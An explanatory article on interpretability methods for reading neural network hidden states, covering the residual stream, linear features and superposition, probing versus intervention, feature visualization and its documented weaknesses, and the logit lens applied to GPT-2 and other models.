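# Reading the hidden states of neural networks by projecting them into inputs, words or images

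## What is a hidden state, and what does projecting it mean?

A hidden state, or activation, is the list of numbers that a neural network holds at one point in its computation. The network computes one long list after another between receiving an input, such as pixels or pieces of text, and producing an answer. People can't understand these lists just by looking at them. Since the early 2010s, researchers have built methods that turn them into something readable, such as a picture, a ranked list of words or a sentence. These methods project the hidden state, in the loose sense that they map it from the network's own coordinates into a space that people already understand.

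A network computes in steps called layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by a matrix of weights learned in training, then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of the resulting vector is called a unit, or neuron. In an image classifier, a unit might take a large value when the image contains a curve and a value near zero otherwise. A direction is a weighted mix of units. It can be a single unit, but most directions combine several, such as 0.6 of unit 4 minus 0.8 of unit 9. The dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, measures how far a hidden state lies along a direction. A state with 5 in unit 4 and 1 in unit 9 scores (0.6 × 5) − (0.8 × 1) = 2.2 along the direction above.

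### The residual stream and the unembedding

Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a lookup table gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. From then on the layers do not replace the vector at a position. They add to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the update as

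$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is whatever that layer computes. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions (so, strictly, $F_\ell$ depends on their states as well), and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately.

After repeated updates, the final state is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer extracts information from the stream with a linear map and adds its result back, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens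 of thousands in large ones.

Getting from the last state to a word takes three more operations. A normalization step rescales the vector. In the common variant RMSNorm, it divides by the root-mean-square of the entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Next comes the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalized state with a token's vector is that token's score, or logit. Finally the softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), with $\lambda(x)$ for the state that the context $x$ produces and $\gamma(y)$ for the vector of token $y$,

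$$\Pr(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\right)$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding ten to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

So the network has a built-in translation for the final state. The state at the first layer is nearly as easy to read because, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), it encodes little more than the identity of the current token. The states in between are harder to read.

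### Why the numbers carry no labels

Training rewards a language model for predicting text well. It does not reward it for storing "plural" or "Paris" in any particular place. In fact, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, and the model would behave exactly as before with completely different numbers inside. Entry 1,207 of the vector therefore has no meaning that a person could look up. (Units inside an MLP are a different case, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.)

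Certain inputs produce a hidden state, and that state leads to certain outputs. People can read both the inputs and the outputs, so they can use either to label the hidden state.

Feature visualization works on the input side. It starts from noise or some other neutral input and adjusts it step by step until a chosen unit or direction responds as strongly as possible. The other families work mostly from the output side. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to an intermediate state, as if the remaining layers added nothing. The tuned lens does the same after applying an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) trained for that layer to match the model's final output. The Jacobian lens multiplies the state by the average derivative of the final state with respect to it, which estimates how a small change at this layer would change the final state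 across many contexts. Steering amplifies a state or adds a vector to it, lets the network run on, and treats the resulting text or image as the readout. A verbalizer is a second language model, often a copy of the first with further training, that takes the hidden state as input and describes it in sentences.

### Concepts as directions

Most of these methods assume that a network represents a concept as a direction. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as though the space had a gender direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) states the idea for networks in general. A feature is roughly any property of the input that the network tracks. If features 1, 2 and so on have strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and directions $W_1, W_2, \ldots$, then the hidden state is $x_1 W_1 +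 x_2 W_2 + \ldots$. This assumption is attractive because it means a feature can be read with a dot product and inserted by adding a vector.

The evidence for this is mixed. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version (every feature a network uses is a linear direction) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has counterexamples, such as several language models that represent the days of the week as points around a circle. The weak version has much support but is hard to refute, since no single counterexample counts against it. Even the success of word arithmetic depends on the test. GloVe, a set of word vectors, scored 75% on an early collection of analogies but below 30% on a larger one.

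How well a linear classifier can read a concept from hidden states also depends on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its hidden states were only 62–75% accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white piece. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers instead used classifiers to identify whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, which showed that the hidden states already contained the information in linear form.

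A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but a language model seems to track far more concepts than there are dimensions in its hidden state, which usually has a few thousand. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates this in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network learned to represent only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

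Packing features together this way causes interference. *Math for AI safety* (2026) works through the pentagon example, where neighboring directions are 72° apart. If two neighboring features are both active at strength 1, the dot product for either of them is 1.31 instead of 1. By the same arithmetic, an absent feature scores 0.31 when only its neighbor is active. Interference is much weaker in high dimensions, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. But a small positive score for one concept may still come entirely from another.

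Superposition would also explain why single units often respond to several unrelated things, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that such mixed units can arise even when a network has enough units to represent each thing separately.

### Present, predicted, used

Suppose a readout of a middle layer gives the word "plural". One could take this to mean that the hidden state contains information about grammatical number, that the model would output "plural" if it stopped at that layer, or that later layers use grammatical number to work out the answer. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

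Researchers usually test whether hidden states contain some piece of information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from those states. High accuracy suggests that the information is there, provided the probe has not memorized its examples. Barez and colleagues describe one way to check this, which is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. According to the summary of this line of work in *What do your logits know?* (2026), the residual stream contains a good deal of information that the next-token prediction does not reveal.

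To find out what a state predicts, skip the remaining layers and unembed it. This gives a probability for every token, which one can compare with the model's actual output. The standard yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p$ is the reference distribution, $q$ the one under comparison, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree exactly, and it grows when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ considers likely. If the model's output is 50/50 between two tokens and the early readout has 90/10, the divergence is about 0.74 bits. It is not symmetric: swap the two distributions and it drops to 0.53.

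A hidden state can contain information that doesn't show up in the model's prediction. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet…", the model has to predict "is" or "are". A probe can use whatever direction best separates singular from plural subjects, but which word the model scores higher depends only on where the state lies along the difference between the unembedding vectors for "is" and "are". If the state separates singular from plural along some other direction, a probe can detect the distinction even though it doesn't affect the prediction. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) finds this in Pythia-6.9B, one of a family of open models with saved checkpoints from training. Early in training, the model's hidden states encoded the subject's number before its output expressed it.

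Showing that later layers use information in a hidden state requires an intervention. In ablation, one removes a component or a direction and compares the output before and after. One can replace a layer's output with zeros or with its output on a different prompt, or subtract from $h$ its component along a direction $v$. In steering, one replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and lets the network continue. Both methods can mislead. An ablation may change nothing because the network holds a second copy of the information, and a steering vector may disturb several features at once.

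Still, interventions turn up clear cases of information that sits idle. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small models trained on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could recover three quantities: the nesting depth, a distance, and the most recent bracket still open. Ablating the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance. Blocking the attention link to the most recent open bracket wrecked it. In the larger Pythia models, *Lagged Coupling* (2026) tracked a direction that a probe had found over the course of training. At 12 billion parameters the target variable's expression along that direction grew 57-fold, yet its measured effect on the answer stayed at about 0.1% of that expression. (At that size the effect was also below the noise floor of the measurement, so it may well be zero.)

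*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) measures the gap between what a hidden state encodes and what the output uses. It divides the information that the output carries about the correct value by the information that the hidden state carries about it. The ratio runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 0 means that the state encodes the correct value but almost none of that information reaches the output. This is a narrow sense of "used", since it counts only what reaches the output and doesn't show which layers were involved.

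A readout can also omit information that the model is using. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the Jacobian lens readout. It did appear when the model was asked directly when the events took place.

One reason word readouts miss things is that a component can affect the output by two routes. Its direct effect goes through the residual stream straight to the unembedding, with every other component held at its original value. Its indirect effect goes through later components that respond to its output. Ablating a component and letting everything downstream react measures the total effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that unembedding a layer's output gives a good approximation of the direct effect alone.

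The researchers compared the two measures in a 7-billion-parameter language model on prompts that ask for facts. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect suggested, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 increased its own contribution, and later MLP layers that had been suppressing the leading token suppressed it less. In the middle layers, where this was strongest, such responses made up for roughly 70% of the loss. By contrast, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so judging them by the words they unembed to would wrongly suggest that they hardly mattered.

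## What does an input built to excite one unit show, and when does it mislead?

Researchers can find out what a unit responds to by running a large collection of photographs through the network and looking at which ones activate the unit most. Feature visualization instead builds a new input, using a procedure called activation maximization.

Write $a(x)$ for the unit's activation on the input $x$. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the standard update, known as gradient ascent:

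$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

The derivative measures how much the activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. For example, suppose a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2$ from two pixels, both at 0.5. The derivative is 2 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, so a step with $\eta = 0.1$ moves them to 0.7 and 0.4 and raises the activation from 0.5 to 1.0. In a deep network the derivative changes with the image, so the procedure recomputes it at every step. It may get stuck at a local maximum, where no small change raises the activation even though some very different image would excite the unit more.

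The target need not be a single unit. Much of this work uses convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image, and a channel is the set of one filter's outputs across all positions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, mostly maximized whole channels. They also made pictures of output classes, which came out better when they maximized a class's logit instead of its probability. The usual explanation is that the softmax probability of "dog" depends on every logit, so the optimizer can raise it by suppressing the evidence for all the other classes. They also suggest that the softmax may be harder to optimize through. For a direction $v$, *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximizes $h(x) \cdot v / \|h(x)\|$, where $h(x)$ is the hidden state. Because of the division by the state's length, making the state longer without changing its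 direction doesn't raise the score.

### Why plain ascent gives noise

Following the derivative alone produces an image full of fine, high-contrast speckle, yet the unit responds to it strongly. Olah and colleagues link this speckle to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Part of the cause seems to be how convolutional networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. Operations that skip or merge positions leave checkerboard patterns in the derivative, and repeated steps add those patterns to the image. A more general cause is probably that training shapes a unit's response to photographs, but almost no arrangement of pixels looks like a photograph. The optimizer can therefore search a huge space of images where training never constrained the unit's response.

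Researchers therefore restrict the search, and their restrictions determine much of what the result looks like. The simplest restriction is a penalty. *SALVE* (2025) visualizes features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. It subtracts two terms from the activation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; a(x) - \lambda_1 \|x\|_2^2 - \lambda_2 \,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

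The first penalty discourages extreme pixel values. The second, total variation, adds up the absolute differences between neighboring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, even though the first penalty treats them the same. Total variation and blurring the image at each step both suppress high frequencies, meaning rapid changes from pixel to pixel, so they also weaken genuine edges.

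With random transformations, the procedure shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step. Speckle that excites the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place no longer excites it after a shift of a few pixels, whereas an eye still looks like an eye. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scale changes of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps.

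A Fourier parametrization describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients of light to fine stripes, and the optimizer adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. Olah and colleagues scaled the waves to have equal energy. This changes which direction counts as steepest, so good pictures develop faster and with less speckle, but the possible images and how strongly each one excites the unit stay the same. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the ascent or also leads it to different local maxima.

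The strongest restriction is a learned prior. Researchers train an image generator on real photographs and then search over its inputs, so every candidate image looks fairly natural. This method gives the most realistic results, but it may be unclear whether a detail comes from the unit or the generator.

At the far end of this scale, researchers pick photographs from a dataset, and these contain the correlations of the real world. Boats usually appear with water, so photographs alone may not be enough to tell whether a unit responds to hulls or to waves. Olah and colleagues argue that optimization can separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. This argument becomes weaker as a method borrows more from real images.

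Even a good optimized image can give too narrow an impression of what a unit responds to. For one channel, the basic procedure produced what looked like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images together and added a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they all had the texture of fur. The photographs that excited the channel most also suggested that it responds to fur, and one of them showed a spoon with a fur-like color and texture. Images optimized for another unit showed cats, foxes and cars, which fit no single description.

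### Newer networks

On larger, newer networks, the older methods often give repetitive patterns that people can barely recognize. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduces MACO, a method that treats an image as a sum of waves. It fixes each wave's strength at a level typical of photographs and optimizes only the phases, which determine how the waves line up.

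*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers are distributed similarly to those of real reference images, instead of maximizing an activation. The reference images are random photographs of a class or, for a hidden unit, the image patches most relevant to it. The method can also weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit, so that a picture of an animal's ear does not include the grass behind the animal.

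To compare the methods, they made pictures of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The network that each picture came from then classified it, and so did CLIP, a separately trained model that matches images with text. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each model classified correctly for two source networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-L-32.

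| Images | ResNet-50, by the network itself | ResNet-50, by CLIP | ViT-L-32, by the network itself | ViT-L-32, by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3 | 6.7 | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 24.9 | 17.5 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 89.6 | 56.0 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 65.8 |

The Fourier and MACO pictures were usually misclassified even by the network they came from. Both methods had tried to maximize the score of the correct class, but some other class evidently scored even higher. VITAL's scores should be discounted somewhat, because its pictures imitate the statistics of photographs from the correct class. In a study with 58 people, participants also described VITAL's pictures more accurately in their own words. This shows that people can recognize what is in the pictures, but not whether the pictures help them predict the unit's response to a new image.

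### Inverting a whole hidden state

Representation inversion uses the same machinery with a different objective. Given the hidden state $h(x_0)$ that a real image $x_0$ produced, it searches for an input with a matching hidden state:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \|h(x) - h(x_0)\|^2 + R(x)$$

where $R(x)$ penalizes unnatural images. Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi reconstructed images from hidden states in 2015, in the same work that introduced the total variation penalty.

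Suppose a layer keeps only the sum of two pixels. If the original values were 0.3 and 0.1, inversion might return 0.2 and 0.2, which shows that the layer preserves overall brightness but loses the difference between the pixels. Activation maximization of the same sum would turn both pixels white, whatever the original image was. Inversion shows what one hidden state retains about one input, while activation maximization searches for the input, out of all possible inputs, that excites a unit most. Neither method shows how later layers use the information.

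### Building text that excites a unit

Gradient ascent relies on small changes. A pixel can go from 0.50 to 0.51, but no token lies between "dog" and "cat". One workaround is to optimize the embedding vectors, which are continuous, and then replace each one with the nearest real token. The resulting text can turn out to excite the unit only weakly. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched over actual tokens instead. ("Dreaming" is their name for feature visualization in text.)

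An unconstrained search of this kind returns gibberish, the textual counterpart of speckle. Their objective therefore includes a penalty for unnatural text:

$$L_\lambda(t) = a(t) - \lambda \, \mathrm{CE}(t)$$

Here $t$ is a prompt, and the cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}(t)$ is the average of $-\log p$ over its tokens, where $p$ is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the preceding ones. A larger $\lambda$ favors fluent text over strong activation. Since no single value suits every unit, the method keeps eight prompts, each with its own $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10.

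At each step, the method uses the derivative to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the objective, and shortlists 512 for every position. It then makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with a single token replaced by one from the shortlist, and runs them all through the model to find the best one for each value of $\lambda$, which it keeps. It tests the variants because the derivative estimates the effect of small changes and may be wrong about a jump from one token to another. Every 30 steps, the method discards all the prompts but one and builds a new population from it, which helps it escape dead ends.

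Thompson and colleagues tried this on Pythia-12B. One neuron in layer 10 responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". It also responded to "exmaple", a misspelling that would take a very large dataset to find. Prompts that combined several such phrases, like "ie for example", also produced strong responses. At a typical level of fluency, the optimized prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of ordinary text. The highest activation overall was about 10.

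But the label "example neuron" fits only the top of the neuron's range. Almost every prompt that produced an activation above 5 had to do with examples, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5. The highest activation also depended on the starting point, varying from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs, so a single run could easily have missed the pattern. The prompts that most strongly activated a neuron in layer 3 had no clear theme. They contained list numbers, words like "subsystem" and the word "depending". For random directions in the residual stream, searching 100 million tokens of real text did slightly better than optimization when the optimized prompts also had to be reasonably fluent.

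Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, applied improved versions of the method to 205 features that sparse autoencoders had found in Gemma and Llama models. Prompts from their best version excited 97% of these features more strongly than the top examples from a training corpus did, and stayed within a range of fluency based on human writing. For one feature, the corpus examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but prompts about famous people from the past produced higher activations. Another feature had a misleading published description, and the prompts GPT-4o wrote from it missed what the feature responds to. The optimized prompts showed that it responds mostly to the number "1".

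Optimization can find inputs that excite a unit more strongly, and so correct a label that is too narrow or wrong. But Thompson and colleagues warn that the inputs that excite a neuron most may not represent how it typically works.

### Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

If a visualization explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to other images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), using Inception-V1, the convolutional network that Olah and colleagues had studied. Participants saw reference images that produced very high or very low activation in one channel. These references were either photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method. Participants then chose which of two new photographs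 would excite the channel more. One came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom, which made the task about as easy as possible.

In the first experiment, 10 participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Guessing would give 50%. Correct answers also came about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The gap was wider in the second experiment, where 23 participants under the same conditions scored 72% with synthetic references and 91% with photographs. With just one strongly activating reference image, the scores fell to about 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. People with experience of such networks did no better than others, and channels chosen for their clear visualizations were only slightly easier than random ones.

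One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should make sense of how a unit behaves on natural inputs. A high score also doesn't prove that a participant knows what causes the response. If a unit responds to hulls and every reference photograph contains water, the participant can pick the right test image by looking for water.

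Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could tell what in an image causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different place. The square reduced the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that would still excite the channel more. The researchers recruited 323 people online and gave each person one kind of reference.

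People were right 60% of the time without reference images and 66% to 67% of the time with them, whether the images were synthetic, photographs, partly blurred photographs or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images (with margins of three to five points). Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored in the same range. On this network and with this method, the optimized synthetic images gave no detectable advantage over ordinary photographs, even though isolating the cause of a response is supposed to be their strength and should have helped in this task.

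### Networks built to fool the method

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualizations have nothing to do with how they process photographs. Their first construction starts with a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. They add a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one, and three more units:

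$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

The constant $k$ is larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$. Suppose $k = 100$ and an image gives $D = 2$ and $F = 8$. If the image is a photograph, then $E = 1$, so $B = 0$ and $C = 8$, and $A = 8$, which matches the feather unit. If the image is synthetic, then $E = 0$, so $B = 2$ and $C = 0$, and $A = 2$, which matches the donut unit. Gradient ascent starts from noise and passes only through images that the classifier recognizes as synthetic, so it produces a picture of a donut for a unit that responds to feathers in photographs.

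Geirhos and colleagues attached such a circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1 and could then rearrange the visualizations at will. They also made a unit's visualization resemble the Mona Lisa by replacing $D$ with a filter that contained a fixed image. Manipulating the whole layer lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier correctly distinguished photographs from synthetic images more than 99% of the time.

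A second construction, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that optimized images usually drive a unit well beyond the highest activation that any photograph produces. Geirhos and colleagues added a term to each unit that is zero throughout the range of activations that photographs produce and dominates above it. In one layer of ResNet-50, all 512 units then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

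An auditor who knew about a particular trick could probably detect it, or could stop the ascent before the activation got too high. Geirhos and colleagues accept this but expect an adversary to respond with a new trick. Switching to photographs would not fully solve the problem either. They cite Nanfack and colleagues, who changed which photographs excite a unit most while leaving its feature visualization the same.

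### What the extremes of a function reveal

These constructions work because a function's maximum reveals little about its other values. Geirhos and colleagues formalize this by treating a unit as a function $f$ from images to numbers between 0 and 1. They assume an ideal visualization that returns the exact images with the lowest and highest activations, along with the activations themselves, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. They then ask how well anyone could use this information to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

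One can always guess the midpoint between the two values, and the error will never exceed half the range. The main theorem shows that for neural networks in general, no rule for using the visualization can guarantee anything better. Whatever the rule, and whatever the function $f$, there is another function $f'$ of the same type with exactly the same visualization, for which the prediction is off somewhere by at least

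$$\frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The inputs that minimize and maximize a unit's activation don't determine how it responds to inputs in between. Suppose a unit's input is a single pixel, and its activation is 0 for black and 1 for white. The activation might stay close to 0 until the pixel is almost white, or jump close to 1 as soon as the pixel is no longer black. Both functions have the same extremes, but for a mid-gray pixel one is near 0 and the other is near 1. A second theorem shows that, without further knowledge, one can't even reliably tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the minimum or to the maximum.

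Extra assumptions help little. If the function always rises or always falls as its inputs increase, the bound stays the same. If the function is convex (bowl-shaped), the unavoidable error is still a quarter of the range. Knowing a limit on how fast the activation can change helps only when the limit is low. Even linear functions can be ambiguous when there are two or more inputs. For two pixels between 0 and 1, the functions $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ both have a minimum at (0, 1) and a maximum at (1, 0), yet at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. Of the types Geirhos and colleagues considered, only constant functions and straight lines in one variable are always predictable from their extremes.

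If the theory is right, people should find simpler units easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with existing data on how well people could predict 84 units of Inception-V1. People did somewhat better on units for which the direction of ascent changed less in the first few steps (a correlation of −0.36). A second measure of linearity, based on the whole path, showed no relationship, so the support for the theory is weak at best.

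### Is an ordinary network any different?

The natural defense of feature visualization is that nobody has tampered with an ordinary network. The theorems guarantee that a misleading twin exists for every unit, but not that training ever produces one. One of them covers networks that are the best possible fit to some dataset, but that dataset could be nothing like ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their argument also extends to the photographs that excite a unit most. Yet in the first of Borowski and colleagues' experiments, people got 92% right with such photographs, compared with 82% with synthetic images. In practice, then, images at the extremes of a real unit's response are fairly informative.

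Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction here, because the theorems rule out only a guarantee that a person's guesses will suit a particular unit. The guesses may still happen to suit it. It is not known how often ordinary training produces misleading units, but the counterexamples Geirhos and colleagues give are simple functions that a network could easily learn.

Their sanity check addresses the defense more directly, because it uses an unaltered Inception-V1. They reason that if a picture optimized for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units between input and output as photographs of cats do. They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualizations of each class's output unit. In every layer, they ranked the units by how active they were for each image, then measured how similar the rankings were for visualizations and photographs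 (a rank correlation). They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, meaning that photographs of a class were about as unlike its optimized picture as they were unlike photographs of other classes. Similarity rose only in the last third. A reviewer asked whether any unusual image would score this low, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs of objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, two such photographs of the same kind of object were much more alike than a visualization and ImageNet photographs of the same class.

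This weakens the defense considerably, because the fooling circuit depends on processing natural and synthetic inputs differently, and an ordinary network already does that. That makes it risky to assume that whatever excites a unit in a synthetic image also excites it in photographs.

Still, the check does not establish that the pictures are wrong. Suppose a visualization correctly isolated a zebra's stripes and left out the legs, the grass and the sky. Most units in the middle layers would then behave differently than they do for a photograph of a zebra, so the picture would score poorly even though it had identified the cause of the unit's response. The check also covered only ten output classes, one network and one visualization method, and it did not test hidden units. Geirhos and colleagues note that a picture could also pass the check and still mislead. If a unit responds to grass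 and its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass, the picture would pass without showing that the cow is irrelevant.

Görgün and colleagues did not include this check in their main experiments on VITAL, but they did map the hidden states of photographs and visualizations of five dog breeds in a network's second-to-last layer. The photographs formed five clusters. The Fourier method's visualizations all fell in one spot, far from any photograph, while VITAL's fell in the middle of the correct clusters. VITAL would probably do well on the path comparison too, since it works by matching the activations of real photographs, but a good score would then mean less than it would for a method not optimized to match them.

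Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to form hypotheses about a unit, and other methods to confirm them.

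## What does the logit lens read at each layer?

A transformer turns its final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same operations to a state from an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Here norm is the model's final normalization. The formula follows from the way a transformer adds up the outputs of its layers. As Belrose and colleagues show, the final state $h_L$ equals any earlier state plus all the updates that come after it:

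$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)$$

The logit lens sets every update in the sum to zero, which leaves $h_\ell$, and unembeds the result. After the last layer no updates remain, so the readout equals the model's actual output.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "France" and (−1, −1) for "the". We ignore normalization for now. The prompt is "The capital of France is", and the state at a middle layer is (0.5, 2). Its dot products with the unembedding vectors give logits of 0.5 for "Paris", 2 for "France" and −2.5 for "the". The softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.81 for "France" and 0.18 for "Paris". At a later layer the state is (3, 1), which gives "Paris" a probability of 0.88 and "France" 0.12.

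If the model stopped at the middle layer, its most likely output would be "France". The later layers added (2.5, −1), which moved Paris from 1.5 logits behind France to 2 logits ahead. These numbers don't establish that the model identified the country and then used it to look up the capital. The state might point toward France only because the word is in the prompt, and the later layers might have brought in "Paris" from another token position without using the France coordinate. Testing this would require changing that coordinate and checking whether the later layers still add (2.5, −1).

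A readout also always has a top token, even for a random vector, because the softmax distributes 100% of the probability over the vocabulary. If the state had a third dimension in which all three token vectors were zero, the lens would not show anything stored there.

### What the layers of GPT-2 unembed to

The pseudonymous nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. The main test ran the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 dimensions, on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Very early layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind. By the middle layers, the token that the model would eventually rank first was usually already near the top. After "GPT-3, an aut", an early readout was "oreceptor", which later changed to the correct "oregressive". The readouts converge on the model's own output even when that output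 is wrong. After "175", for example, the readout changed from "million" to a comma, although the text continued with "billion".

In GPT-2, the input token was no longer the logit lens's top-ranked token after the first layer. Nostalgebraist had expected the readings to change gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a token's embedding unembeds to roughly the token itself.

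However, the network had not discarded the input. An addendum to the post reported each layer's rank for the input token, which was often in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257. That is too low to appear in a list of top tokens, but well above chance. In one prompt, the first sentence began "Sometimes, when people say plasma" and the second began "Other times, when people say", so "plasma" was the obvious next word. GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word reached the top rank only in the last few layers. To copy a word, a model needs some record of it, and "plasma" did keep an unusually high rank through the layers at the position where it first appeared.

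A lens like this isn't guaranteed to work, because a network could rotate its hidden states at every layer and still perform the same computation, which would turn the readouts into gibberish. Nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. The first is that each layer adds to the stream, so it is easiest for the network to learn to leave the coordinates as they are. The second is that training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, and the lens works much worse on models such as GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT.

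The intermediate readouts are not early drafts of the output in every model. Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, applied the lens to speech models that listen and talk at the same time. While a user was speaking, the model PersonaPlex produced silence, but its middle layers unembedded to words the user was about to say. After the user said "explain their", for example, one of the top tokens was "pro", and the user went on to say "pros and cons". Only the final layers favored the model's own output.

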